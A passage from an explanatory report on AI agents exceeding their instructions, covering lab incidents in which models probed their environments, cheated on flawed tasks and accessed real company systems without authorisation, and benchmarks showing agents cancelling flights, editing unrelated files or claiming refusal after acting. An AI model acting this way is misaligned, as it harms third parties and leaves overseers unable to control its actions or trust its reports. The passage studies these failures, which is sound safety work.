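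Pursuit of the assigned task explains much more. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercises. When it replayed the research model's run and added a way to end an impossible task without penalty, the model used that option every time, within four turns of losing its target. OpenAI's agents had a similar problem. Their test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

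OpenAI also found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment during one training run, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. The agents were exploring to find ways to cheat on their tasks. Anthropic likewise suspects that models learn to cross boundaries from flawed tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to exploit such flaws, and it carried out the attack in 38% of runs of a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of eight ordinary Claude models did.

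The prompts in Anthropic's tests also contributed, because they wrongly ruled out internet access and didn't specify which systems were off limits. In replays, Opus 4.7 interacted with the real company's system about 69% of the time. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Telling the model more about the company's real history had no effect, since it already knew the company was real.

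The misconfiguration made Anthropic's four incidents possible, but it doesn't explain what the models did once they were online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Training in worlds that restart is a more plausible influence than a novelty bonus. Anthropic suggests that its models may assume they are in a simulation when unsure, because so much of their training takes place in one. When the Atari agents died, the restart only returned them to familiar screens, which earned little novelty bonus. A language model could similarly learn that entering a made-up card number or resetting someone else's password harms no one. Mythos 5 sometimes used this excuse during training, when it was in fact in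 a simulation.

But on the computer tasks where the excuse mostly appeared, it became less common, falling from 0.65% of attempts early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training. Anthropic found no single root cause for the model's biased reasoning.

Training in simulated tasks can also make a model more careful. Anthropic built impossible tasks that reward a model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. A version of Mythos 5 trained with more tasks designed to teach such limits averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (least biased) to 10 (most biased), compared with 4.1 for the released version. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy, and now calls that a mistake. So training in a world with restarts doesn't have to produce a reckless agent,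 and much depends on whether the training ever rewards stopping.

Researchers could measure the effect of a novelty bonus by training the same model with and without one and comparing how often each version oversteps its instructions on a simulated network, but no such comparison seems to exist.

### Do agents stop before it is too late?

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a missing instruction or conflicting records, and the agent should refuse it or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair completely right.

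The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should complete but only 59.1% of those they should decline. If these two abilities were unrelated, an average model would get both tasks right in about 48% of pairs, close to the actual average of 45.7%. A model's skill at finishing tasks is therefore a weak predictor of its ability to recognise when it should stop.

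The models were no more careful when a task would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the cases that called for an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that called only for information. Some changes can be undone, so this is an imperfect test of whether agents recognise irreversible actions.

But some failures were clearly of that kind. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of runs where the agent should have held back, its final message amounted to a refusal even though it had already acted or delivered what it should have withheld. GPT-4 showed a milder mismatch between words and actions in the robot maze.

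In 74% of the failures that arose partway through a task, the agent had already seen the warning in a tool's output and carried on, so more information wouldn't have prevented most of these failures. Liu and colleagues tested models available by May 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Agents can also overstep while completing a legitimate task. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that coding agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks. Tests that check only the finished work would not detect these changes.

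*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) presents 60 puzzles in which looking before acting, usually the safe choice, can itself be irreversible. The agent may read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can prevent it from changing the fact it needs to change.

Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the much older GPT-4o-mini read the trap record in a quarter to three quarters of attempts. DeepSeek Flash rarely did. The first three played perfectly when reading had no such effect, so they could solve the puzzle. A bonus for information gain would give an agent an extra reason to open the trap record, as it would for the door to the pit.

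A one-sentence reminder in the rules removed between a third and half of these three models' mistakes, and repeating it on every record removed most of them. No reminder helped GPT-4o-mini. Anthropic found a similar effect of timing when it reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier.
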